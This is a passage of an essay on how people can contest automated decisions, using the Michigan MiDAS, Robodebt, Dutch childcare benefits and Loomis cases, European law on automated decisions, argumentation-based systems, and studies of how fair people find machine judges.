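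The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of the state's final review. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 per cent of the total. The agency then reviewed the 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the program had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. About 44,000 mistaken findings of fraud had therefore gone unappealed. The gap between the two rates doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent them the more suspicious cases.

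Missing reasons didn't cause most of these mistakes. The agency concluded that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS often blamed them wrongly because its rules treated silence or a discrepancy as proof of intent. A clearer letter might have prompted more people to explain their mistake, but it wouldn't have changed those rules.

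In other cases the data were misleading, because employers reported wages by the quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost her job in February and truthfully reported no income in March could appear to be hiding wages. If the agency had given its reason, that it thought she was working in March, she could have sent it her dismissal letter.

Including such a sentence would have taken very little effort. The Michigan Court of Appeals noted that the agency already had the facts, and the federal district court thought the agency would only have had to modify its forms.

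The agency's director had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, not as a result of claimants' appeals. That November, the US Department of Labor concluded that the automatic findings violated federal regulations. Local journalists also investigated, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, an error rate of 93 per cent, which comes from an earlier review of some of the cases.

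The federal district court held that the notices were inadequate, though it left open how they had affected each claimant. In 2023 an appeals court (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw) granted two supervisors immunity and declined to decide whether the notices were constitutional. It stressed that the four remaining claimants had been able to appeal before the state took any money from them. That is a fair point about the formal procedure, but a right of appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know what to argue.

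### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt depended on a calculation that anyone could do by hand. To recover benefits it believed it had overpaid in earlier years, the government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, explains that people whose figures didn't match received a letter asking them to disprove the claim or pay.

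Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the second half, and declares that she is earning nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she received benefits, although her declarations were true.

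She could have found the mistake in a minute if someone had shown her the calculation. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that letters didn't explain why or how a debt had arisen, and that for certain periods they had no phone number. The organisation represents legal centres that help benefit recipients, so it isn't neutral, but its account fits the official inquiry's findings on the scheme as a whole.

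Even if the letter had clearly explained the decision, she would still have had to prove that she had earned nothing in the second half of the year. That might have required payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the power to demand these records from whoever held them, but it left the work to her.

The main fault was the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, concluded that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The law relied on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. The missing reasons made this fault harder to discover. A recipient who doesn't know that the government has averaged her income will argue about her payslips instead of asking what law allows the averaging.

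The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The prime minister apologised that June.

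Robodebt raised debts but generally did not make findings of fraud. Someone can owe money because of an innocent mistake, and often because of the government's own. But a demand to disprove a debt implies that the recipient gave false figures, and the commission concluded that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". An unexplained demand can feel like an accusation to someone who can't tell whether the agency thinks she made a mistake or lied.

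### The Dutch label for intent or gross negligence

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority demanded that parents repay benefits and treated many of them as fraudsters. Officials could also record that a debt was due to "intent or gross negligence", a label that expressly concerned blame. According to Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), a report by the government's internal auditors, intent meant acting knowingly and willingly, or knowingly accepting a considerable chance of the result. Gross negligence meant blameworthiness bordering on intent, including serious carelessness by someone who should have realised that they might receive too much.

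Parents with this label could not get a personal payment plan. For example, a mother who owed €12,000 and could afford €100 a month would pay €2,400 over two years under a personal plan. The authority would then stop actively collecting the rest, though for three more years it could deduct money from certain refunds and back payments. Under the standard plan, she would have to repay the full debt within two years, at €500 a month.

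Each definition requires someone to consider what the parent knew or should have known. Officials generally granted a personal plan if the debt was below a threshold and assessed the parent's fault if it was above. But from 10 to 22 February 2016 they skipped the assessment and applied the label to every childcare debt of more than €3,000 for a single year, and to debts for other benefits that totalled €5,000 or more. The auditors found that about 990 people received the label in those 13 days, and that nobody had assessed the substance of about 920 of their cases.

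The size of a debt is poor evidence of intent. A parent who honestly misunderstood the rules for three children could owe far more than one who lied about a few hours of care. The Michigan agency could have stated its grounds in a better letter to Scott, but the Dutch authority had no reason to give these 920 people except the amount they owed, because nobody had asked whether they were at fault.

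The figure of 920 covers only 13 days, so we can't tell from it how many people received the label without an assessment between 2012 and 2019. The auditors' other findings suggest that the usual assessments were often unreliable too. Many of the staff were new or temporary and knew little about debt collection, and the auditors found no internal checks on whether they followed the procedures.

The government had begun to acknowledge the problem in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), a letter to the lower house of parliament from the junior finance minister responsible. She wrote that officials had often applied the label to parents who should not count as fraudsters. A small sample suggested that they had sometimes applied it even for debts below €1,500, which should have automatically qualified parents for a personal plan. She also disclosed an early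 draft of a memo that discussed using veiled language to prevent objections. The draft's status was unclear, so it doesn't prove that officials followed this advice, but whoever wrote it understood that people object less when they can't tell what an agency has decided about them.

Automation made the problem worse when parents sought help with their debts. From March 2015, the tax authority used a program to prepare letters to debt counsellors. Above certain amounts, staff didn't have to assess the grounds for refusal, and the program sent a letter stating that the authority would not cooperate with a settlement. In July 2018 the rules changed so that blame could no longer be the main consideration, but nobody updated the program. The authority didn't reconsider a refusal unless the parent and her counsellor asked. By 2021 it had started to examine about 400,000 of these letters.

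Much of the wider scandal had other causes. A parliamentary committee's report, published by the Tweede Kamer, criticised the government and parliament for passing a harsh law without a hardship clause. A mother who made a minor mistake might understand exactly why she had to repay her benefit and still be ruined by the repayment. The committee also criticised the authority for processing people in groups and for using the label, which it considered a gross violation of the duty to do justice to individual situations.

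The lack of reasons caused harm of its own. In a group of cases known as CAF 11, the authority stopped payments before making any inquiries, left parents unsure which documents were missing, and decided objections late, according to Auditdienst Rijk. A parent could send forty documents and still fail to contest the decision because the authority had not said which one it wanted. An advisory committee concluded that the authority had been biased in these cases and that the usual legal remedies gave little or no protection, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. The government was still releasing documents in March 2026, when it published Rijksoverheid's *Memo's toets opzet of grove schuld (O/GS)* (2026), a set of memos about the test for intent or gross negligence, after a request from a member of parliament.

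### A secret risk score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a system that was secret in a different way. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report in which COMPAS, the risk tool described earlier, rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. COMPAS's maker treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how much weight it gave to each fact about him. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

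The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores. But a judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. The report must also include a warning to the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including that its method is secret and that it relies on data about groups. Judges may use scores to help identify low-risk offenders who could safely stay out of prison, but this use is hard to separate from deciding who goes to prison.

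Loomis knew more than Scott did. He knew what he had pleaded guilty to, he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score, and the judge gave reasons for the sentence. But he could dispute only the facts behind the score, not how COMPAS applied its method to them.

A risk score is also a prediction, not a finding of blame. COMPAS didn't assess whether Loomis had done wrong or had an excuse, and his guilty plea had already established that he committed the two offences. Youth raises the predicted risk because young people tend to reoffend more often, but many courts treat youth as a reason to blame an offender less.

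The secrecy therefore did less damage than it would have in a finding of fraud, provided that judges don't use the score to decide what an offender deserves. That condition is hard to verify. An appeal court can check whether the judge's other reasons are enough to support six years in prison, but it can't easily tell whether the judge would have chosen six years without seeing the words "high risk".

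## What makes an automated decision contestable?

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can in practice challenge it and get it changed if it is wrong. Loomis's risk score was only partly contestable because its method was secret. Giving reasons helps but isn't enough to make a decision contestable. The hospital could send the nurse a full page of reasons and then refer her appeal to a clerk who has no power to change the decision.

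### What a challenge needs

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process already requires public agencies to give people understandable notice and a chance to object, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems were undermining both.

One of her examples is a Colorado benefits system that required caseworkers to record whether homeless people applying for food stamps were beggars, although no federal or state policy called for the question. If the system turned an applicant down, the caseworker might have entered a false answer, or the programmers might have written their own rule, such as that a person staying with relatives for a few weeks isn't homeless, when under federal law she can be. The applicant would need a different argument against each error, and the system kept no record of which had happened.

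Citron therefore wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules the system applied at each step and of who entered the facts. In the nurse's case, the trail might show that a program treated the pump's alarm as genuine because nobody had logged a fault, so she would know which record to look for.

Even with that record, the official who hears her appeal may assume the computer is right. Citron calls this automation bias, and notes that it wouldn't disqualify him, because courts usually remove adjudicators only for a personal stake or connection. Citron proposes training hearing officers to expect errors and requiring them to explain in detail why they relied on a system's output. She cites research in which both measures made people check more carefully.

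Examining a program properly may require hiring an expert, which is expensive. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing her interest and the likely benefit of more procedure against the government's interests, including cost. Suppose a claimant stands to lose $3,000 and an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the program. Her case alone doesn't justify the fee. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the expert will find an error that would otherwise wrongly cost 2,000 future claimants $3,000 each, the expected saving is $300,000, six times the fee.

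Citron argues that a correction to software benefits every later case at almost no extra cost, whereas a right to a full hearing for every suspended pupil would cost the schools money each time. Her argument is sound, but it depends on how likely the program is to contain a serious error. A court must estimate that likelihood before anyone has examined the program, and every claimant has an incentive to say it is high. Courts could first require some sign of a wider problem, such as several similar complaints.

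Challenges also reveal mistakes that an agency might otherwise never notice. Citron observes that if a terrorist gets past the software that screens air passengers, the government may well study what went wrong, but it probably won't if the software flags a four-year-old. Similarly, an agency that misses a fraud loses money and may investigate, but if it accuses an innocent claimant, it often learns of the mistake only if she objects.

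American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on checks of whole systems, such as audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right to challenge decisions. They classify contestation schemes by whether the schemes use precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they mainly provide procedures or also establish substantive rights. A hospital rule might give nurses 30 days to appeal an automated finding of blame, whereas a standard might promise them a fair opportunity to respond. Both are procedural, and a substantive right would add a ground for winning, such as a ban on blaming nurses who took reasonable care.

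Precise rules help people who have no lawyer. American law on disputed credit card charges, one of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, sets deadlines for the card company and stops it from collecting the disputed amount while it investigates. A similar rule would have helped the Michigan claimant whose tax refund the agency took while his protest was pending. But no rule can list every excuse for skipping a check, so a scheme for contesting blame also needs a standard. It also needs a substantive right, because without one the nurse may get a prompt and courteous hearing at which nothing she proved would count in her favour.

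For the nurse, a working challenge would require at least the following:

- **Notice.** She has to know that there is a finding against her and that a program helped to make it.
- **Grounds.** The hospital has to tell her which acts it blames her for, which norm she broke and why her excuse failed.
- **Evidence.** She needs the ward log, the pump's maintenance record and the program's record of her case, all of which the hospital holds.
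- **A reviewer with power.** Someone has to be able to consider new evidence and cancel the finding.
- **Time.** She needs long enough to prepare, and any penalty should wait until the appeal is over.

A failure in any of these can make the others useless. A generous reviewer can't help a nurse who never received the notice, and winning an appeal helps a nurse less if the hospital dismissed her a year earlier.

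The reviewer is usually a human being. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That is a good reason not to let a reviewer overrule a program on a hunch, but it is a weaker objection to a reviewer who considers new evidence, such as a maintenance record from the nurse that the program never received.

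How much this objection matters also depends on what appeals are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* examines utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of fair procedure. On a simple utilitarian view, an appeal is valuable only because it corrects errors, so a hospital should abolish any appeal that adds more errors than it removes. If the hospital instead owes the nurse a hearing because it is accusing her, some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. The second view is more convincing for blame than for credit scores, since blaming her implies that she had reasons for what she did and could have acted otherwise. But a hearing does not serve her interests if it makes a false finding against her more likely.

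Appeals also take time, and courts often turn to automation because they don't have enough time. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, argues that AI can't fully solve courts' problems with delay and public criticism, partly because judicial power demands high standards of participation and contestability. A court could still use some of the time it saves on routine files to hear the people who object.

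### The European right to challenge a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

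A benefit agency will usually rely on a law instead. Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, but doesn't require them to include these three. A claimant accused of fraud may therefore have to look in national legislation for the details of her right to object. The nurse's hospital would struggle to qualify for any of the exceptions unless a law authorised its program, because it can employ nurses without letting a program find them at fault, and an employee's consent means little if she is afraid to refuse.

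The hospital might try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign each finding. The EU's Court of Justice limited a similar strategy in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, 2023). A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

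According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that in such circumstances calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, as the German court had pointed out, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can violate it even if nobody has complained. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

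The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to extend to findings of fault. If a software company sends the hospital fault scores and the managers confirm nearly all the high ones, Article 22 probably still covers the scores, despite the managers' signatures. The answer is less clear if they reject a third of the high scores, because the CJEU referred to a score on which others draw "strongly" and which plays a "determining role", without giving a percentage.

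The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what such an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her even suggested she was creditworthy.

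The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her express her view and contest the decision, which she can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

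An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought the company should disclose much more: the formula, the value it assigned to each of the customer's characteristics, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. The CJEU's version is easier to understand but harder to verify. A short explanation can be wrong, as the customer had already discovered, and she can't tell that from the explanation alone.

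Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that a company making this claim must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. This is a better compromise than accepting the company's claim unchecked, though it would not have helped Loomis directly even in Europe, since the GDPR doesn't cover criminal sentencing.

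The case also shows how long it can take to enforce a right to an explanation. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company's explanation was inadequate. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years later and still left the Austrian court to decide what the company had to disclose. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. A nurse might do so over the loss of her job, but she would need another job in the meantime.

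### The AI Act and the British rules

Article 22 still leaves out decisions in which a person plays a real part. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers many of these. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects a person, and she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many that evaluate workers or help decide who receives public benefits. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The nurse would therefore have a right to an explanation even if her manager had thought hard before signing. Article 86 doesn't give her a right to a new hearing, so she would have to find that right elsewhere.

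Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear when people can start using it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules that classify them take effect. A nurse would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

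Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by automated means alone, provided they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as health data, which could matter if a program took the nurse's sick leave into account. The rules don't apply if there is meaningful human involvement in the decision, so a British nurse might have to prove that her manager merely clicked "confirm". That would be difficult without records of how long he spent on each file and how often he disagreed with the program.

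The British approach relies more on people challenging decisions. An automated decision that breaches Article 22 is unlawful even if nobody contests it. The British rules allow many such decisions, and a person who doesn't respond to the notice may get little practical benefit from the safeguards.

### Weights and counterfactuals

These laws require explanations but don't specify what form they should take. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) cites scholars who argue that only an explanation that justifies the output fully supports a challenge. Each common technical method of explanation gives the nurse something different to dispute.

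Suppose a simple program adds up points and blames anyone who scores 45 or more. It adds 40 for skipping the check and 30 for dismissing the alarm, and subtracts 20 for a misleading label. The nurse scores 50. If the hospital shows her these figures, which engineers call feature weights, she can correct a false entry or argue that 30 points is too many for dismissing the alarm, knowing that any figure below 25 would clear her. But the figures don't include a reason for the 30 points, so she has no reasoning to rebut. With more complicated systems, the weights are often only estimates of what mattered in a particular case.

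A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Here the hospital could write, "Had you done the check, you would have been cleared," because she would then have scored 10. The CJEU suggested that this sort of explanation might be enough, and it is easy to understand without knowing anything about the program. It can also expose a bad criterion. If the letter said, "Had you been a permanent employee, you would have been cleared," she would have a strong ground of appeal.

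But there are usually several true counterfactuals, and the hospital chooses which to send. The nurse would also have been cleared if she had heeded the alarm, because her score would have been 20. If the letter mentions only the check, she may use her appeal to defend the wrong act. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting her run other cases through the program herself. She might test what it would have decided if the label had been clear, or if she had been born in another country, and keep the results as evidence.

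Even then, she could ask only about facts for which the program has an entry. Suppose everybody on the ward knew that this pump's alarm went off for no reason several times a night. That is a good excuse for ignoring the alarm, but the program has nowhere to record it. To get the right result, she would have to persuade someone to enter, falsely, that she never dismissed the alarm. Weights and counterfactuals let her dispute what the program considered, but she also needs a way to add relevant facts that it left out.

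### Arguments that attack one another

Computational argumentation, a branch of AI, provides a way to do that. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out its standard theory in 1995. A program represents a dispute as a graph, in which each point is an argument and each arrow shows that one argument attacks another. Later versions added arrows for support. The program then works out which arguments survive:

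1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat until nothing changes.

In the nurse's case, "she skipped the check" supports blame. "The label misled her" attacks blame, and "the alarm warned her" attacks the excuse about the label, because a nurse who has had a warning can't rely on the label alone. Nothing attacks the argument about the alarm, so the program accepts it, rejects her excuse and blames her. She then adds that the alarm was known to misfire:

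| Argument | Role | Before her reply | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| She skipped the check | Supports blame | Accepted | Accepted |
| The label misled her | Attacks blame | Rejected | Accepted |
| The alarm warned her | Attacks the excuse about the label | Accepted | Rejected |
| That alarm was known to misfire | Attacks the warning | Not yet made | Accepted |
| She is to blame | Verdict | Accepted | Rejected |

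She has reversed the verdict without denying that she skipped the check or dismissed the alarm. She knew what to challenge because the graph showed that her excuse had failed only because of the alarm. To restore the finding, the hospital has to attack one of her arguments, perhaps by showing that an engineer had repaired the alarm the day before. She needs access to the maintenance record to check such a claim.

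Unlike a language model that writes its own explanation, the program calculates the verdict from the arguments in the graph, so defeating one of them can change the result. Developers can combine the two by having a language model turn the nurse's statement into arguments and propose the arrows between them, while a simpler program does the calculation. The nurse would still have to check the model's work, because it might leave out her best point or misread it, and its choice of arguments could be biased even if the calculation is correct.

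Tests of such a system should therefore check how its verdicts respond to replies, as well as whether they match an answer key. Citron proposed that agencies test their software on invented cases, designed by independent experts, before they introduce it and whenever policy changes. For an argumentation system, the experts could add a good reply to a case and check that the verdict changes, then add an irrelevant one and check that it doesn't. They could also write the same good reply in fluent and in broken English and check that the verdict is the same. A system might score well on accuracy and still fail these tests, because most of its cases might never have been challenged.

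### Who decides which attacks count

The nurse won because the graph treated the misleading label as a complete answer to the charge. The hospital could object that the second check exists to catch misleading labels. If the program accepts this objection as another attack on her excuse, she is blamed again, even though she has answered the one about the alarm. The calculation can't determine whether the objection should count, because that depends on how much care a nurse owes her patient, which is what the parties disagree about.

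Some systems use numbers to allow for partial excuses. Each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, and under one simple formula an attack reduces it:

strength = starting strength × (1 − strength of the attacker)

Suppose blame starts at 0.8 because she skipped the check. The label starts at 0.6 and the alarm at 0.7, and the program blames her if blame ends above 0.5. Before she replies, the alarm reduces the label's strength to 0.18, and blame ends at about 0.66. If her evidence that the alarm misfired has a strength of 0.9, the alarm falls to 0.07, the label rises to about 0.56, and blame drops to about 0.35, which clears her. If her evidence has a strength of only 0.3, perhaps because the alarm seldom misfired, blame ends at about 0.56 and the program still blames her.

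The results so far seem sensible, but they depend on the label starting at 0.6. If whoever set up the program had started it at 0.35, blame would end at 0.52 even if she proved beyond doubt that the alarm was worthless. The choice of one number would have decided her case before she said anything, much as the programmers in Colorado may have decided other people's cases by writing a question. She would also need to be able to challenge that number, with reasons why a misleading label should excuse more than it allows.

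The hospital could let its disciplinary panel choose the starting strengths and publish them along with the kinds of attack the program accepts. That would give nurses something specific to criticise, but some will have excuses the panel didn't foresee. If a nurse writes that a colleague told her he had already done the check, and the program has no arrow for relying on a colleague, someone must have the authority to add one. The hospital would then have to decide whether to reopen earlier cases in which nurses gave the same excuse.

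## Do people accept being judged by a machine?

The hospital's nurses may object to being judged by a program at all, even if they can answer every charge. Researchers have mostly tested for this objection by describing a decision to participants, telling some that a person made it and others that a machine did, and comparing their reactions.

### How fair machine judges seem

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had 1,710 Americans read a story in which a decision goes against John Smith. Depending on the version, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, has to stay in jail until his trial on a drug charge, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. The versions also differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable.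 Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

On average, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, and each improvement again raised the rating by about 0.3. These differences are modest. Judging from the reported standard errors, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second.

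An algorithm that gave John both improvements therefore scored about as well as a human judge who gave him neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But the improvements raised human judges' scores about as much, so they close the gap only if human judges don't offer them too. This could happen, since many human proceedings include no hearing and a machine might provide one cheaply.

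The study also used "interpretable" in a narrow sense. Participants read that the decision-maker used a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor mattered. That would tell him what caused the decision but wouldn't justify it.

To find out why people preferred the human judge, the researchers asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker seemed, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. In the bail experiment, doubts about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and doubts about thoroughness for 27 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for understanding John's perspective and 2 per cent for letting him make his case. This suggests that people might accept machines that proved more accurate. But the analysis rests on assumptions nobody can verify. Someone who dislikes machines might call them both inaccurate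 and unfair, even though the story described the algorithm as highly accurate. Accuracy is also a more natural concern in bail decisions, which depend on what John will do next, than in judgments of blame.

Only the sentencing story involved weighing blame, and John had already pleaded guilty in it. The gap between human and machine judges was 0.56 points in that story and 0.35 in the camera refund story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues infer that human judges may have no special advantage even when a case depends on the defendant's state of mind. The experiment was too small to support this, because its results are compatible with a gap 0.65 points wider for sentencing than for refunds.

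### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found a much stronger reaction when they asked whether machines should make such decisions at all. In one of their nine studies, 240 people from the United States and Canada read that parole decisions were made either by a supercomputer called CompNet or by a committee of experts and community representatives. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. This difference was 1.6 standard deviations, about five times the gap in the larger bail experiment.

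The studies asked different questions, which probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' participants read that the state already used an algorithm and rated how fair its procedure was, while Bigman and Gray's participants could say that nobody should use one. The parole story also mentioned the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony, which may have made a committee seem more suitable.

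Bigman and Gray think that people object partly because they believe machines can neither fully think nor feel. Participants rated the capacity for feeling of one machine, CompNet, at 1.20 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score. People who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker also tended to find its decisions less acceptable. But when the researchers made a machine seem more capable of feeling, people were no less averse to its decisions. Perhaps the change was too small to matter, but the result counts against the idea that a more sympathetic manner would make people accept a machine judge. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the aversion. Stressing its expertise also reduced it, but only when the researchers made the machine's advantage over people especially obvious.

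The aversion persisted even when a machine's medical or military decision turned out well, but that doesn't make it irrational. Someone who agrees with Véliz that a machine without feelings cannot act for moral reasons could consistently object to one that always reached the right result.

### Adding reasons or a human reviewer

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, examined what happens when official letters give reasons. They showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters gave only the result, and others added one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how much each explanation raised the fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a letter that gave only the result:

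| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule and why it led to this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Giving reasons specific to the case helped automated decisions more than human ones, and reduced the gap between them from about half a point or more to about 0.2 points. Perhaps people assume that an official has looked at the case but need evidence that a machine has. In bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, though, participants wanted both human and AI decision-makers to justify their decisions.

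The first row is more worrying because a statement that the authority followed the regulations, which gives no reason for the decision, still produced about a quarter of the benefit of a specific reason when a machine had decided, and almost half when a person had. When a human official rejected a university applicant, participants rated this statement about as highly as a real reason.

A human reviewer can also close the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some decisions came from a person, some from an algorithm, and some from a person who had considered an algorithm's recommendation. The design compared thorough reviews with brief ones, according to a seminar notice,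 NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Having a person consider the algorithm's recommendation eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when that person barely examined the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like human decisions.

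A manager who clicks "confirm" on every finding might therefore satisfy most of the public, though probably not European law after the SCHUFA judgment.

Most of this evidence comes from people who read about a stranger and had nothing at stake. A nurse who might lose her job could care far more about getting a hearing than a participant cares about John's. Roughly a fifth of those in the bail experiment also misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so the real effect of a hearing may be larger than the measured one.

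Attitudes may also have changed. The John Smith experiments ran in September 2020 and March 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and their algorithm only received a transcript of what John said. A language model can reply to each of his excuses, which might make a hearing seem more real or make him suspect that the model is only humouring him. Greater familiarity has not obviously made people comfortable with machine judges, since both studies published in 2026 still found that people rated them less fair.

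### When a robot corrects people

The experiments so far concern decisions about other people. Zhu and colleagues' proposal that robots should rebuke wrongdoers depends on how people respond when a machine criticises them. Elder reports that these researchers found people liked robots more when the strength of the robots' objections matched the seriousness of the wrong. But this doesn't show that people behave better when a robot objects.

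In *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, Wen, Kim and colleagues tested how people behaved after a robot gave them a mild reminder rather than a rebuke. They paid 119 people online to count how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared in pages of a book. After the first round, each participant watched a video in which a small humanoid robot told them to find all the articles. For some, the robot appealed to a rule, saying that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data. For others, it appealed to their role, saying that a good research participant helps researchers. Half of the participants then spent at least six minutes writing about what the robot had said and how convincing it was, and everyone did a second round.

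Those who had done the writing made on average 3.6 fewer errors than in the first round. The others made only 0.2 fewer, so the robot's words had little apparent effect unless people stopped to think about them. Whether the robot appealed to a rule or a role also made no clear difference. The data were about five times as likely if this choice had no effect as if it had one.

This is awkward for the Confucian case, which relies on roles. An earlier experiment had suggested that appeals to roles worked better when people had a chance to reflect. Wen and colleagues expected the same, but their results favoured no difference. They can reply that Confucian ethics also values self-reflection, which did seem to help. But every participant saw the robot, so the experiment can't show that the robot contributed anything, and six minutes spent writing about a note from the researchers might have worked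 just as well.

Other evidence suggests that robots may not be able to produce the shame that Zhu and colleagues want to cultivate. Besides the students who revised more when they thought a computer had criticised their drafts, Elder mentions older people who may prefer a robot's help with bathing and using the toilet because it is less embarrassing. Neither case involves wrongdoing, and a nurse who has harmed a patient might feel ashamed however she hears about it. But if people generally feel less judged by machines, a robot's rebuke is probably less likely to shame them.

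### What acceptance proves

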